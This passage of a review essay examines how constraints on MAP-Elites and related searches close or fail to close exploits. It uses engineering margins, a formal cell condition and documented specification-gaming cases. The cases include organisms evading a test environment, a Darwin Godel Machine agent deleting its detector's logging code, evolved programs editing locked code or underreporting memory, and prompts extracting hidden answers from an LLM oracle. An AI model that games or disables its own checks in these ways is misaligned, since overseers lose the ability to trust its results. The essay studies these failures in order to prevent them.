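where t is the limit, μ the prediction, σ its standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. In that work, a design counts as feasible if this probability is above 50%. With a single constraint, this is the same as comparing the prediction with the limit and leaving no margin. All three brackets pass, and A takes the cell because it is the lightest, although its actual stress is 13 MPa too high.

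With a margin of 10 MPa, the predicted stress may be at most 240 MPa, so A fails and B is the lightest bracket that passes. B is also the lightest of the three that actually meets the limit, so this margin adds no unnecessary weight. With a margin of 20 MPa, only C passes, and it is 0.1 kg, or about 5%, heavier than B. The extra weight is unnecessary in this cell, but the engineer can't know that without simulating B.

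How dangerous A is depends on what the limit represents. If the metal yields at 375 MPa and the engineer set the limit at 250 MPa to get a safety factor of 1.5, A still has a safety factor of 1.43. It probably won't fail under the expected load, but the prediction error has reduced the margin meant for overloads and flaws in the metal.

Errors like this are more common among elites than among designs in general. Suppose the search tries ten brackets that are lighter than any safe one, all with an actual stress of 260 MPa. Each has a 16% chance of a predicted stress below 250 MPa. If the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one passes the constraint and beats every safe design in the cell. A margin of 20 MPa reduces this chance to about 1.3%.

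### Choosing a margin

A margin that is adequate for a single part may be too small for an archive. If 500 elites all sit two standard deviations inside the limit, the model implies that about 11 of them are unsafe, before accounting for the search's tendency to select designs with favourable errors. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) distinguishes constrained optimisation, where the final design must meet the limits, from safe optimisation, where every design tested must do so with high probability. The user of an archive may choose any elite as the final design.

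The probability penalty in SAIL adds a margin without requiring the engineer to set one. If a bracket's score is 1 divided by its weight, multiplying it by the probabilities in the table gives 0.40 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.50 for C, so C scores highest. The size of the margin depends on the scale of the score, because a larger gain in performance can outweigh a larger risk.

The usual way to estimate the chance that a design meets several constraints is to multiply the probabilities of meeting each one. *Good Enough is Better* (2025), a study of alloy design, warns that this estimate can be overconfident when the constraints are strongly correlated. Suppose an alloy has a 50% chance of being strong enough and a 50% chance of being ductile enough. Multiplying gives 25%, but if the changes that strengthen the alloy also make it more brittle, the true chance could be close to zero.

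The choice of margin could also be left until after the search. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) describes an archive in which each cell holds up to ten sequences that trade off predicted quality against certainty. A similar archive for brackets could trade off weight against the chance of meeting the stress limit, and so keep A, B and C in the same cell. If a simulation later showed that A was unsafe, B would still be available, whereas an archive with one elite per cell would no longer hold it. SAIL reduces this problem by filling a new archive each time it updates its models.

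Some engineers check feasibility only at the end. *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems* (2026), which doesn't use MAP-Elites, had surrogates for mass and bending but none for stress, so its search ignored the stress limit. The team then ran full simulations of selected designs and kept those that met the limit. If the full simulation is accurate, this prevents a surrogate error from putting an unsafe part in the final set. But lighter parts tend to carry higher stress, so a search that ignores stress may mostly explore designs that fail the check.

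## When, in principle, does a constraint remove an exploit?

In the game and engineering studies, constraints usually excluded the faults they described, and the search kept the best-scoring solutions that remained. Some of these were good designs and others were new exploits. A cell ends up with a new exploit if that exploit outscores the good designs that also satisfy the constraints.

### The condition for one cell

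Assume that the search finds the best feasible solution in every cell, although real searches often do not. Assume also that every feasible solution is either an exploit or a wanted solution, meaning one that the designer would accept.

Let E be the set of exploits, W the set of wanted solutions and F the set of solutions that meet every constraint. Cell c then holds an exploit if

$$\max_{x \in E \cap F \cap c} f(x) \;>\; \max_{x \in W \cap F \cap c} f(x).$$

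In words, the best exploit still feasible in the cell outscores the best wanted solution still feasible there. Both scores are those the computer records, so a false score counts in full. If the two scores are equal, the cell keeps whichever solution the search found first.

Suppose the best wanted solution in cell 1 scores 6. There are four types of exploit, A, B, C and D, whose best examples in this cell score 10, 8, 7 and 5. Naming a type means adding a constraint that excludes all exploits of that type and nothing else.

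| Types named | Elite in cell 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | exploit A | 10 |
| A | exploit B | 8 |
| A and B | exploit C | 7 |
| A, B and C | the wanted solution | 6 |

The designer never has to rule out D, because it scores lower than the wanted solution. Ruling out C while A is still feasible changes nothing, so a designer who tests constraints one at a time could discard one that will be needed once A is ruled out. The elite's score falls at every step, so a lower QD-score after adding a constraint may mean that the archive has improved.

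In cell 2, the best wanted solution scores only 4 and D again scores 5, so the three constraints that were enough for cell 1 leave D in cell 2, and the designer needs a fourth. An archive is therefore harder to protect than a single design. An optimiser that returns one solution would return D only if D outscored the best wanted solution across all cells, which scores at least 6. D stays in an archive if it outscores the wanted solutions in just one cell, which is most likely where the features make good scores hard to reach.

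Some cells have no wanted solution. Any exploit that the constraints don't exclude stays there, however low its score, unless the archive has a minimum score for entry. If the constraints exclude every type of exploit, the cell correctly stays empty.

Real constraints rarely exclude only one type. If the constraint against A also forbids the wanted solution that scores 6, and the next best wanted solution scores 4.5, D takes cell 1. An overly broad constraint can therefore let an exploit into the archive that was harmless before. A wanted solution that scored 7.5 would beat C even without a constraint against C.

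### Exploits that come in degrees

Types A to D are separate, but many exploits are extreme cases of something ordinary. The 20-metre lens, for example, is at the far end of a range that starts with normal lenses. Suppose the score rises with thickness. Within a cell, a slightly thicker copy replaces its parent and a slightly thinner one does not, so the elite gets thicker until something stops it. If the designer sets a limit of 5 cm, the elite ends up at 5 cm.

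With a margin of 1 cm, the lens ends up 4 cm thick. This reduces the harm, and may eliminate it if thickness only causes trouble above 5 cm. But the thicker of two lenses still scores higher, so the search still increases thickness up to the new limit. To stop the search from favoring thicker lenses, the designer has to change the score, for instance by subtracting the cost of the glass.

*Constrained Optimization*, a textbook chapter on structural design, describes a constraint's Lagrange multiplier as the "marginal price" of making the constraint harder to satisfy. The multiplier is zero if the best solution is not at the limit. It is never negative, because tightening a constraint can't improve the best achievable result. In one example, the task is to minimise $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with $x_3$ at least 4 and $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ at most p. When p rises from 8 to 9, the best solution stays exactly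 on the limit and the minimum falls from 0 to −0.242, close to the −0.25 estimated from the multiplier.

Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, measured how much performance is lost by adding margins to the design of two telecommunication satellites that share a rocket. They maximised how long one satellite could hold its position in orbit before running out of propellant. The best design was exactly at the limits on the duration of the climb to the final orbit and the amount of propellant. They then estimated how often random variation, for instance in thruster performance, would push the design over each limit. The margins are in standard deviations of that variation.

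| Margin on both limits | Lifetime | Chance of exceeding the duration limit | Chance of exceeding the propellant limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.43 years | 50.45% | 50.30% |
| 1 | 20.08 years | 17.70% | 16.39% |
| 2 | 19.74 years | 1.46% | 1.89% |
| 3 | 19.41 years | 0.00% | 0.01% |

Each standard deviation of margin shortened the lifetime by about four months and made failure much less likely. With a margin of one standard deviation, the failure rates were close to the 16% one would expect if the design sat exactly at the new limits. Similarly, in a small test problem in *A Novel Reliability-based Robust Design Multi-objective Optimization Formulation Applied in Chemical Engineering* (2020), the best solution barely met two of the three constraints after they were tightened to require 99.86% reliability.

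Sapin and colleagues also constrained the probability of failure directly. This gave a lifetime of 20.09 years with failure rates of at most 0.26%, and they conclude that fixed margins waste lifetime. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table, because a design this reliable should also satisfy a margin of two standard deviations, yet the search with that margin found a lifetime of only 19.74 years. Unless the variation is much smaller for the new design, the optimiser probably missed better designs in the runs with margins.

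A thickness axis, like the bending axis suggested for the bracket, acts as a series of limits. The elite in the cell for lenses 2 to 3 cm thick will be close to 3 cm.

### The case for exact checks

A constraint permanently removes solutions with a given property if a computer can check that property exactly. A longer run or a cleverer mutation operator can't get a level without an exit into the archive, because the check doesn't depend on how the search found the level. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which reports work with AlphaEvolve, argues similarly that in mathematics, once the checker is correct, the programs that propose solutions can use any method. In its example, a program proposes the centres of circles and the checker computes the radius itself, so the program can't gain by reporting a larger one.

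The list of checks can also be short. There may be thousands of possible exploits, but only those that outscore the best wanted solution need a constraint, and one constraint can exclude a whole family of them. For example, a path check excludes every solution with a sealed-off exit, whatever blocks it.

Even Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an encyclopedia article about why such fixes fail, accepts that they work in small domains. In tic-tac-toe, anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose as the centre. Chess is too large for that, but a program can tell exactly when a game has been won, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

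*Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who expects AI safety research to resemble aviation safety, where he says people patch little problems without a grand theory of why aircraft crash. The comparison fits broken solutions better than exploits, because fixing one fault in an aircraft doesn't usually promote another, whereas removing exploit A lets exploit B take over the cell. It works better when the score doesn't reward the fault, as with a gap in a level that is too wide to jump.

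### The case against patching

Arbital's article on advanced AI argues that when designers block a search's best option, the search is likely to move to the most similar option they haven't blocked. Its example is an imagined system whose goal is to make people happy. When the system plans to give people heroin, the programmers add a large penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, so they penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it then considers inventing a new one. Several patches later, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to advertise it.

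The condition for a cell implies only that the next-best feasible solution takes over, and it need not resemble the blocked one. According to Arbital, we should expect a resemblance because whatever made the blocked option score well often holds for its neighbours too. MAP-Elites makes this more likely because close variants of an exploit tend to have similar descriptors, so they compete for the same cell, and because small mutations produce them easily.

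According to Arbital, the problem should be expected when a search can find such a neighbour, when the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbours, and when nobody can define exactly what is valuable in it. Any MAP-Elites run meets the first condition. The other two hold for only some design problems.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adds in *Edge instantiation* that the highest-scoring solution tends to be extreme in some way. He cites Stuart Russell's observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. Blocking one extreme then usually leads to another rather than to the ordinary solution the designer had in mind. In his example, a machine tasked with filling a cauldron floods the workshop. When its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kg of material, it builds other machines to do the flooding. With the lens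 system, a limit on thickness might lead to an absurd diameter.

*Patch resistant*, a related article, explains that this can go on for many rounds because a simple rule rarely has the same best solution as the complicated preference it stands for. According to the article, a patch-resistant problem may still be solvable, but simple fixes tend to recreate it somewhere else.

Capping the score stops the search from preferring high-scoring exploits, but it does not exclude them. If the designer caps the score at 6, exploits A, B and C tie with the wanted solution in cell 1, and the cell keeps whichever the search finds first. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to AI systems that accept any option that is good enough. In his example, a system that has to fill a cauldron could flood the workshop, because that fills the cauldron too.

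Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Bazzaz and Cooper's level generator, which uses only tile patterns from example levels, comes close to this. Such a list can exclude exploits that nobody has thought of. It also excludes good levels with new patterns, and it can still allow bad levels made of familiar patterns.

Another idea is to infer a general rule from the patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot with separate rules against breaking white, blue and red vases, and raises the question of whether it could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. One commenter on the post is optimistic because learning algorithms tend to learn simple rules, and "no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this fails badly where the wrong rule is the simpler one. The post's author appears to have since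 changed his mind, though the comments give no details. A designer could do the same with an archive by labelling exploits and training a model to recognise more of them, but that would replace an exact check with a fallible one.

Paul, a commenter on Arbital's article, agrees with its diagnosis but doubts that anyone will build advanced AI to maximise a score while ruling out bad solutions ad hoc, because such a design "looks totally doomed". Constrained MAP-Elites has this form, but it is workable because a level generator searches a far smaller domain and a person can inspect a level before anyone plays it.

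### Where each argument holds

Naming exploits in constraints works in a cell where only a few types of exploit outscore the best wanted solution, such as cell 1, which has three. There are few such types if wanted solutions score close to the maximum. When a good level gets the top score of 1, no exploit can outscore it, although an exploit that also scores 1 can keep the cell if it arrives first. There are many types if the score ignores much of what the designer cares about, or if an error in the evaluation can produce scores of any size.

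The checks also have to be exact, because a search that makes many attempts is likely to find even rare errors, as with the overstressed brackets. If the constraint against A wrongly passes 0.1% of the exploits of that type and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 variants gets through is over 99%. Georgiev and colleagues reached a similar view in practice, describing a verifier that resists exploitation as key to finding new results.

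A check can be exact and still test the wrong property, as when an empty list passed the sorting tests. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

The reach of the search also matters, meaning the range of solutions it can produce and the number it tries. Reach makes no difference for a property that the constraints check exactly, but it may decide whether exploits without a constraint turn up. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* imagines the extreme case, a search through all possible future worlds for one that passes a list of checks. Terrible worlds that pass are already among the possibilities, so the search can find one without anyone designing it.

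The Mario search, whose network was trained on human-made levels, had much less reach. Constraints that were sufficient for its 10,000 evaluations might fail after ten million, or after somebody added a new mutation operator. In Arbital's story, too, each patch holds until the system can consider new options. But more reach can help if it raises the best score among wanted solutions faster than the best score among exploits.

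### Testing a finished archive

Nobody can check the condition directly for a real archive, because that would take a complete list of exploits. Designers can still look for signs that a constraint has failed.

The most direct test is to run the search with and without the constraint, using the same number of evaluations and several random starts. Suppose that reviewers inspect 100 random elites from each version without knowing which version they came from. Without the constraint, 40 are exploits of type A. With it, none are, but 35 are exploits of type B. The constraint worked as intended against type A but barely improved the archive, which a count of type A alone would not have shown.

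*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends that reports of exploits state, among other things, the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging what is an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. The unit matters a great deal for archives because elites from the same run share ancestors, so 200 exploits may all descend from one lucky discovery. The number of runs that produced the exploit is therefore a safer measure than the number of elites.

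Another test checks the results against a requirement that the designer withheld from the search, so that it doesn't affect the score, the constraints or the cells. *DEI* (2026) does something similar with MAP-Elites. It evolves programs called warriors, which battle one another in a computer's memory, and judges the results against a fixed set of human-written warriors that played no part in filling the archive.

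The share of elites that fail the withheld requirement is more informative when compared with the failure rate among random feasible solutions with similar features. If 30% of elites fail but only 5% of the random solutions do, selection is probably favouring the fault. If both rates are 5%, the fault is more likely an ordinary defect that selection neither favours nor suppresses. If none of 100 randomly chosen elites fail, the true rate could still be about 3%, or some 23 elites in an archive of 760. Once the designer turns the withheld requirement into a constraint, the next test needs a different withheld requirement.

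A withheld test can also share the weaknesses of the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting exploits by AI coding agents, hid some of the tests for each programming problem. In three cases, an agent's shortcut passed both the visible and hidden tests because the test cases covered the problem poorly. For an archive, withholding a different kind of check is therefore better, such as a human player where the search used an automated one.

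The designer can also count how many elites lie at a limit. For stress limits, *Constrained Optimization* suggests measuring the margin as 1 minus the ratio of stress to allowed stress, so that 0.1 means a margin of 10%. If 180 of 500 brackets have a margin below 0.01 and only 20 have one between 0.01 and 0.02, the score is almost certainly rewarding higher stress. This does not prove an exploit, since Kimbrough and colleagues expect the best solutions to many problems to lie at a limit. But like a violation map, the count shows the designer which limit and which measurement most need checking. If the designer reruns the search with a tighter limit and the cluster moves with it, that would confirm that the score is pushing solutions toward the limit.

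The absence of a cluster doesn't show that a constraint is unnecessary. Under the textbook rule, a constraint can be removed if the best solution isn't at its limit, but this is only safe where no better solution lies beyond that limit. In cell 1, the wanted solution may be far from the limit that excludes A. If the designer removes that constraint, A comes back with its score of 10, and only a run without the constraint would have revealed this.

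## What do documented cases show about loopholes that constraints leave?

In some accounts of corrected searches, closing one loophole only promoted the next-best exploit, as the condition for a cell allows. In others, a single correction was enough. Many of the cases come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and researchers who use language models to evolve programs have reported more since 2025.

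### Walking without feet

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in simulation to collect many different gaits for a six-legged robot, so that after damage, such as a broken leg, it could look for one that still worked. The score was walking speed. The archive had six axes, one per foot, each measuring the share of time that foot touched the ground.

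One cell required a six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground 0% of the time. The team thought this was impossible, but MAP-Elites filled the cell with a robot that flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The measurement left out the first few tenths of a second to focus on steady walking, so any foot contact before the flip didn't count.

The cell condition worked like a constraint, and the search satisfied it literally. The axes measured only the feet, although the team had imagined a robot that couldn't use its legs. Whether the gait is an exploit depends on its purpose, since a robot with damaged feet might need it. Lehman and colleagues class it as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations, and they mention no correction.

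They also describe a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the gripper so that the robot couldn't open or close it, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. MAP-Elites found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper's fingers apart, after which the gripper held the box firmly. The restriction only removed the robot's control of the gripper, so the box could still push it open. If the aim was to rule out grasping, the researchers needed to check whether the gripper was holding the box. Again, there is no record of a correction.

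MAP-Elites is especially likely to find solutions like these. It kept elbow-walking because the gait's cell was empty, whereas an optimiser looking for the single fastest gait would probably have dropped it early.

### A test that organisms evaded twice

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. His system had no archive or scoring function. Organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and those that copied faster became more common.

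Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, without interference from mutations that made them replicate faster. He therefore had the system eliminate any mutant that replicated faster than its parent, a method of constraint handling called the death penalty. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment.

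Replication rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The test therefore recorded no replication, so the mutants passed.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment, so that organisms couldn't recognise the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication with some probability instead of every time. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then replicate faster in the normal environment.

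Repeating the test would have reduced this problem without solving it. A mutant that performed the task half the time would get through ten tests without performing it, and so pass, about once in 1,000 attempts. But one that performed it only 5% of the time would pass all ten about 60% of the time. This second mutant would have a smaller advantage, but small advantages can add up over many generations.

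Ofria finally corrected this by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. The constraint then applied to the organisms' actual replication, so behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped them.

### When one correction was enough

The table lists five more cases from the same collection where the outcome of a correction is known. None of the accounts mentions MAP-Elites or any other archive.

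| Search | Exploit | Correction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that jump (Krcah) | A tall, motionless tower, because the score was the greatest height of the centre of gravity | Score the height reached by the block that started lowest | A new exploit: a creature shaped like a pole kicked its foot into the air and fell head first |
| Low-energy carbon structures (Punch) | All the atoms in the same place | Change the physics model to prevent this | A new exploit: structures that broke another physical law |
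| Simulated creatures that swim or jump (Sims) | Twitching or self-collisions that gained energy from simulator errors | Fix the errors | Other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics |
| Neural networks that learn which items are poisonous (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune) | Eating every other item without looking at it, because food and poison always alternated | Present the items in random order | The problem was solved |
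| Robots in the video game NERO | Wiggling up the walls that players had placed as obstacles | Fix a bug in the game engine | The robots walked around the walls |

Random order worked because the last item gave no information about the next, so no strategy based on the order could succeed, including ones nobody had thought of. But Punch's collaborators ruled out only one impossible arrangement of atoms and left other errors in the energy model. They ended the collaboration after the second exploit.

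Krcah's first measure of jumping and its replacement both gave credit for height even if the creature didn't jump. He could instead have measured the gap between the ground and whichever part of the body was lowest at each moment. The tower would have scored zero, and the falling pole very little.

The NERO case shows that a narrow fix can be enough. After the developers fixed one bug, the search settled on the behaviour they wanted, which was walking around a wall. This was presumably easy to evolve and was the best option left. In the carbon search, by contrast, some impossible structures still had very low energies after the patch, and the search could still reach them.

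Researchers using GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, set an explicit limit on how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computations. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have covered both cases. Lehman and colleagues report that changes to the scoring or to the permitted behaviour "eventually" led to properly repaired programs, but don't say how many changes this took.

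### AlphaEvolve's verifiers

AlphaEvolve, whose program store draws partly on MAP-Elites, provides a detailed case of a corrected verifier. Georgiev and colleagues used it to study how few triangles a large network can have if it contains a given share of all possible links. Mathematicians already know the answer, so the team could compare AlphaEvolve's results with it.

The evolved program had to return 100 networks. The verifier plotted each network as a point, using its share of possible links (ρ) and its share of possible triangles. It then joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise.

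AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than is mathematically possible, because the verifier gave credit for networks that can't exist. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below the curve. For example, a network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, and one with two-thirds of them must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between these densities, the straight line is at 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%.

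The team corrected this with a proven inequality. If C(ρ) is the smallest possible share of triangles, then for any larger share of links ρ′,

$$C(\rho) \le C(\rho') \le C(\rho) + 3(\rho' - \rho).$$

From each point, the verifier now drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then measured the area under all of these lines. In the example, the estimate at the halfway point becomes 22.2%. This is far too high, but an overestimate is safe, and it improves as the program adds networks in between. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. The correction fixed the problem because no set of networks can score better than the true answer.

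An earlier exploit remained unfixed. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function f that makes

$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

as large as possible. Mathematicians had proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. The verifier estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate go wrong and received an impossibly high score.

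The proven limit would have exposed the worst of these functions but made a poor constraint. If the verifier rejected every score above 0.411, a function with a false score of 0.410 would still pass and beat every known legitimate function. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions with bounded values and steps of a fixed width, an approach that worked well on related problems but that they had not tried on this one. It should help because the integral is then piecewise linear in t, so checking the points where its slope changes gives its exact minimum.

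The paper offers less evidence on exact arithmetic, and it doesn't report an exploit that disappeared when the team switched to it. For one problem, they compared a fast verifier they call leaky, which used ordinary rounded numbers, with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they needed exact fractions and extra precision to define a verifier at all.

Like the rule against nearly empty bullet-hell levels, constraints in several AlphaEvolve problems closed loopholes that the team had foreseen. When AlphaEvolve searched for seven cylinders of equal width that all touch one another, it could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the verifier required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. Without a run that omitted this requirement, we can't tell whether AlphaEvolve would have found the exploit.

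### A language model as part of the check

Georgiev and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve write programs to guess a hidden mathematical function. The programs could question a language model, called the oracle, that knew the function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of a pretend currency. Learning the function's value at one point cost 1 unit, and asking the oracle a question cost 10.

The team had told the oracle never to reveal the whole function. But if a program phrased its question in a certain way, the oracle sometimes included the formula in its answer. For example, it began one reply by saying it was easy to decide whether 1/(x + 6) is periodic. The best programs then became faster at getting the oracle to reveal the formula.

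The team fixed this by accepting only "yes" or "no" and counting any other reply as "yes", so a reply could no longer contain a formula. The team reports no further exploit, but the oracle was a cheap model that often gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions. Closing the loophole made the search problem harder. The final program outperformed one that had no access to language models, but it was less reliable than the team had hoped.

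One added check was also enough in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, although the agent there was trained with reinforcement learning, without an archive. A language model judged part of the agent's work. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and made it accept wrong results. The team added a style check that did not depend on the task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further ones.

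### Rules that nothing enforced

Before the correction, the oracle was told not to reveal the function, but the software did not enforce that rule. Other recent exploits also broke stated rules that software did not enforce.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which coding agents improve themselves by rewriting their own code. The system keeps a continually growing tree of agents, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), whereas MAP-Elites keeps one elite per cell. In one experiment, the agents had to correct a fault in which the underlying language model wrote text that looked like software tool use without running the tool. To detect this, the system inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating tool use.

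The instructions told the agents not to change the markers, but one agent removed the code that logged them. The detector then had nothing to find, so the agent scored highly without correcting the fault. Another agent in the same tree had partly reduced the fault without cheating. The team hid the detector's code from the agents while they modified themselves, which made such exploits less frequent but did not prevent this one. The team could have enforced the instruction by keeping the logging code where the agents couldn't edit it.

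*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports such a failure with OpenEvolve, which sorts programs into cells as MAP-Elites does. The search was meant to evolve rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory when space is short. Each rule had to keep a fixed number of items, but the evaluator didn't check this. The search found a program that did nothing, so it presumably kept every item. The team then published results from a corrected evaluation.

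The other failure involved changes to locked code. OpenEvolve lets users mark which part of a program the search may change, but it doesn't enforce the marks when the language model submits its changes as edits, and the default prompt doesn't mention them. In one long run, the program from iteration 1264 contained changes to locked code. The team discarded it and reported the program from iteration 1073 instead, although the search had not kept that one. With only one run, they couldn't tell whether the earlier program was a robust result or a lucky one. The team traces both failures to missing enforcement, since the evaluator didn't enforce a requirement on the output and OpenEvolve didn't enforce the limits on what the search could edit.

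In *Vulcan* (2025), evolved programs decided which items a cache should remove when it was full, and had to report how much extra memory they used for each item. They consistently underreported this figure. The search kept programs in a database, with no grid of cells, and built on the better ones. After 50 iterations, the programs appeared to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%, but the false reports accounted for part of this gain. A checker that measures memory use itself would remove this loophole, just as AlphaEvolve's circle checker computed the radius itself.

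Even a direct measurement can fail if the program controls the object being measured. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, one user describes a run that created a new type of list and redefined its length. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever value the program has defined. Copying the contents into an ordinary list before counting them would be safer.

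The AlphaEvolve developers had also collected common patterns that lead to exploits and given them to an AI reviewer, which examined each experiment before it started. The reviewer was good at finding the common exploits, but others still often emerged during the search. One user said closing the loopholes took "a lot of effort". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise reports that AlphaEvolve found unintended exploits and that preparing a successful search involved a large overhead.

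The harm from a missed exploit depends partly on how the search chooses parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* warns that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread through the population. Its system therefore doesn't let a program become a parent if the reviewer has flagged it. Plain MAP-Elites is less exposed because it chooses parents regardless of score. In an archive of 500 elites, a single exploit supplies about one parent in 500 until its offspring take over other cells.

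### Which cases reach print

These cases can't show how often constraints fail. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. They were looking for surprises, so contributors had little reason to report constraints that worked as expected. There is also no record of how many searches the contributors ran without incident.

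Some exploits also go unreported. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers often treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and carry on. A loophole that was quick to close is unlikely to appear in a paper, so published accounts may overstate how hard loopholes are to close.

What happened after a correction is even less certain. Cases like Krcah's and Punch's are more likely to be reported because a second exploit makes a better story. But a report that a correction worked may mean only that nobody noticed the next exploit. Krcah's second exploit looked like a nearly tenfold improvement in scores, and he discovered the problem only by watching the creatures move.

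Georgiev and colleagues provide a better sample because they set out to report results for all the problems they attempted, even those they tried only briefly. They describe exploits in at least two of their 67 problems and in the guessing game. However, they don't claim to list every exploit, and they designed some of the verifiers after learning from earlier mistakes.

There is even less evidence on MAP-Elites itself. The accounts of the walking robot and the gripper do not describe any correction. The AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve studies do, but they report on selected programs and constructions, not on how many stored programs were exploits before and after each correction. A team could therefore remove an exploit from its best result without knowing whether variants of it remained in other cells.
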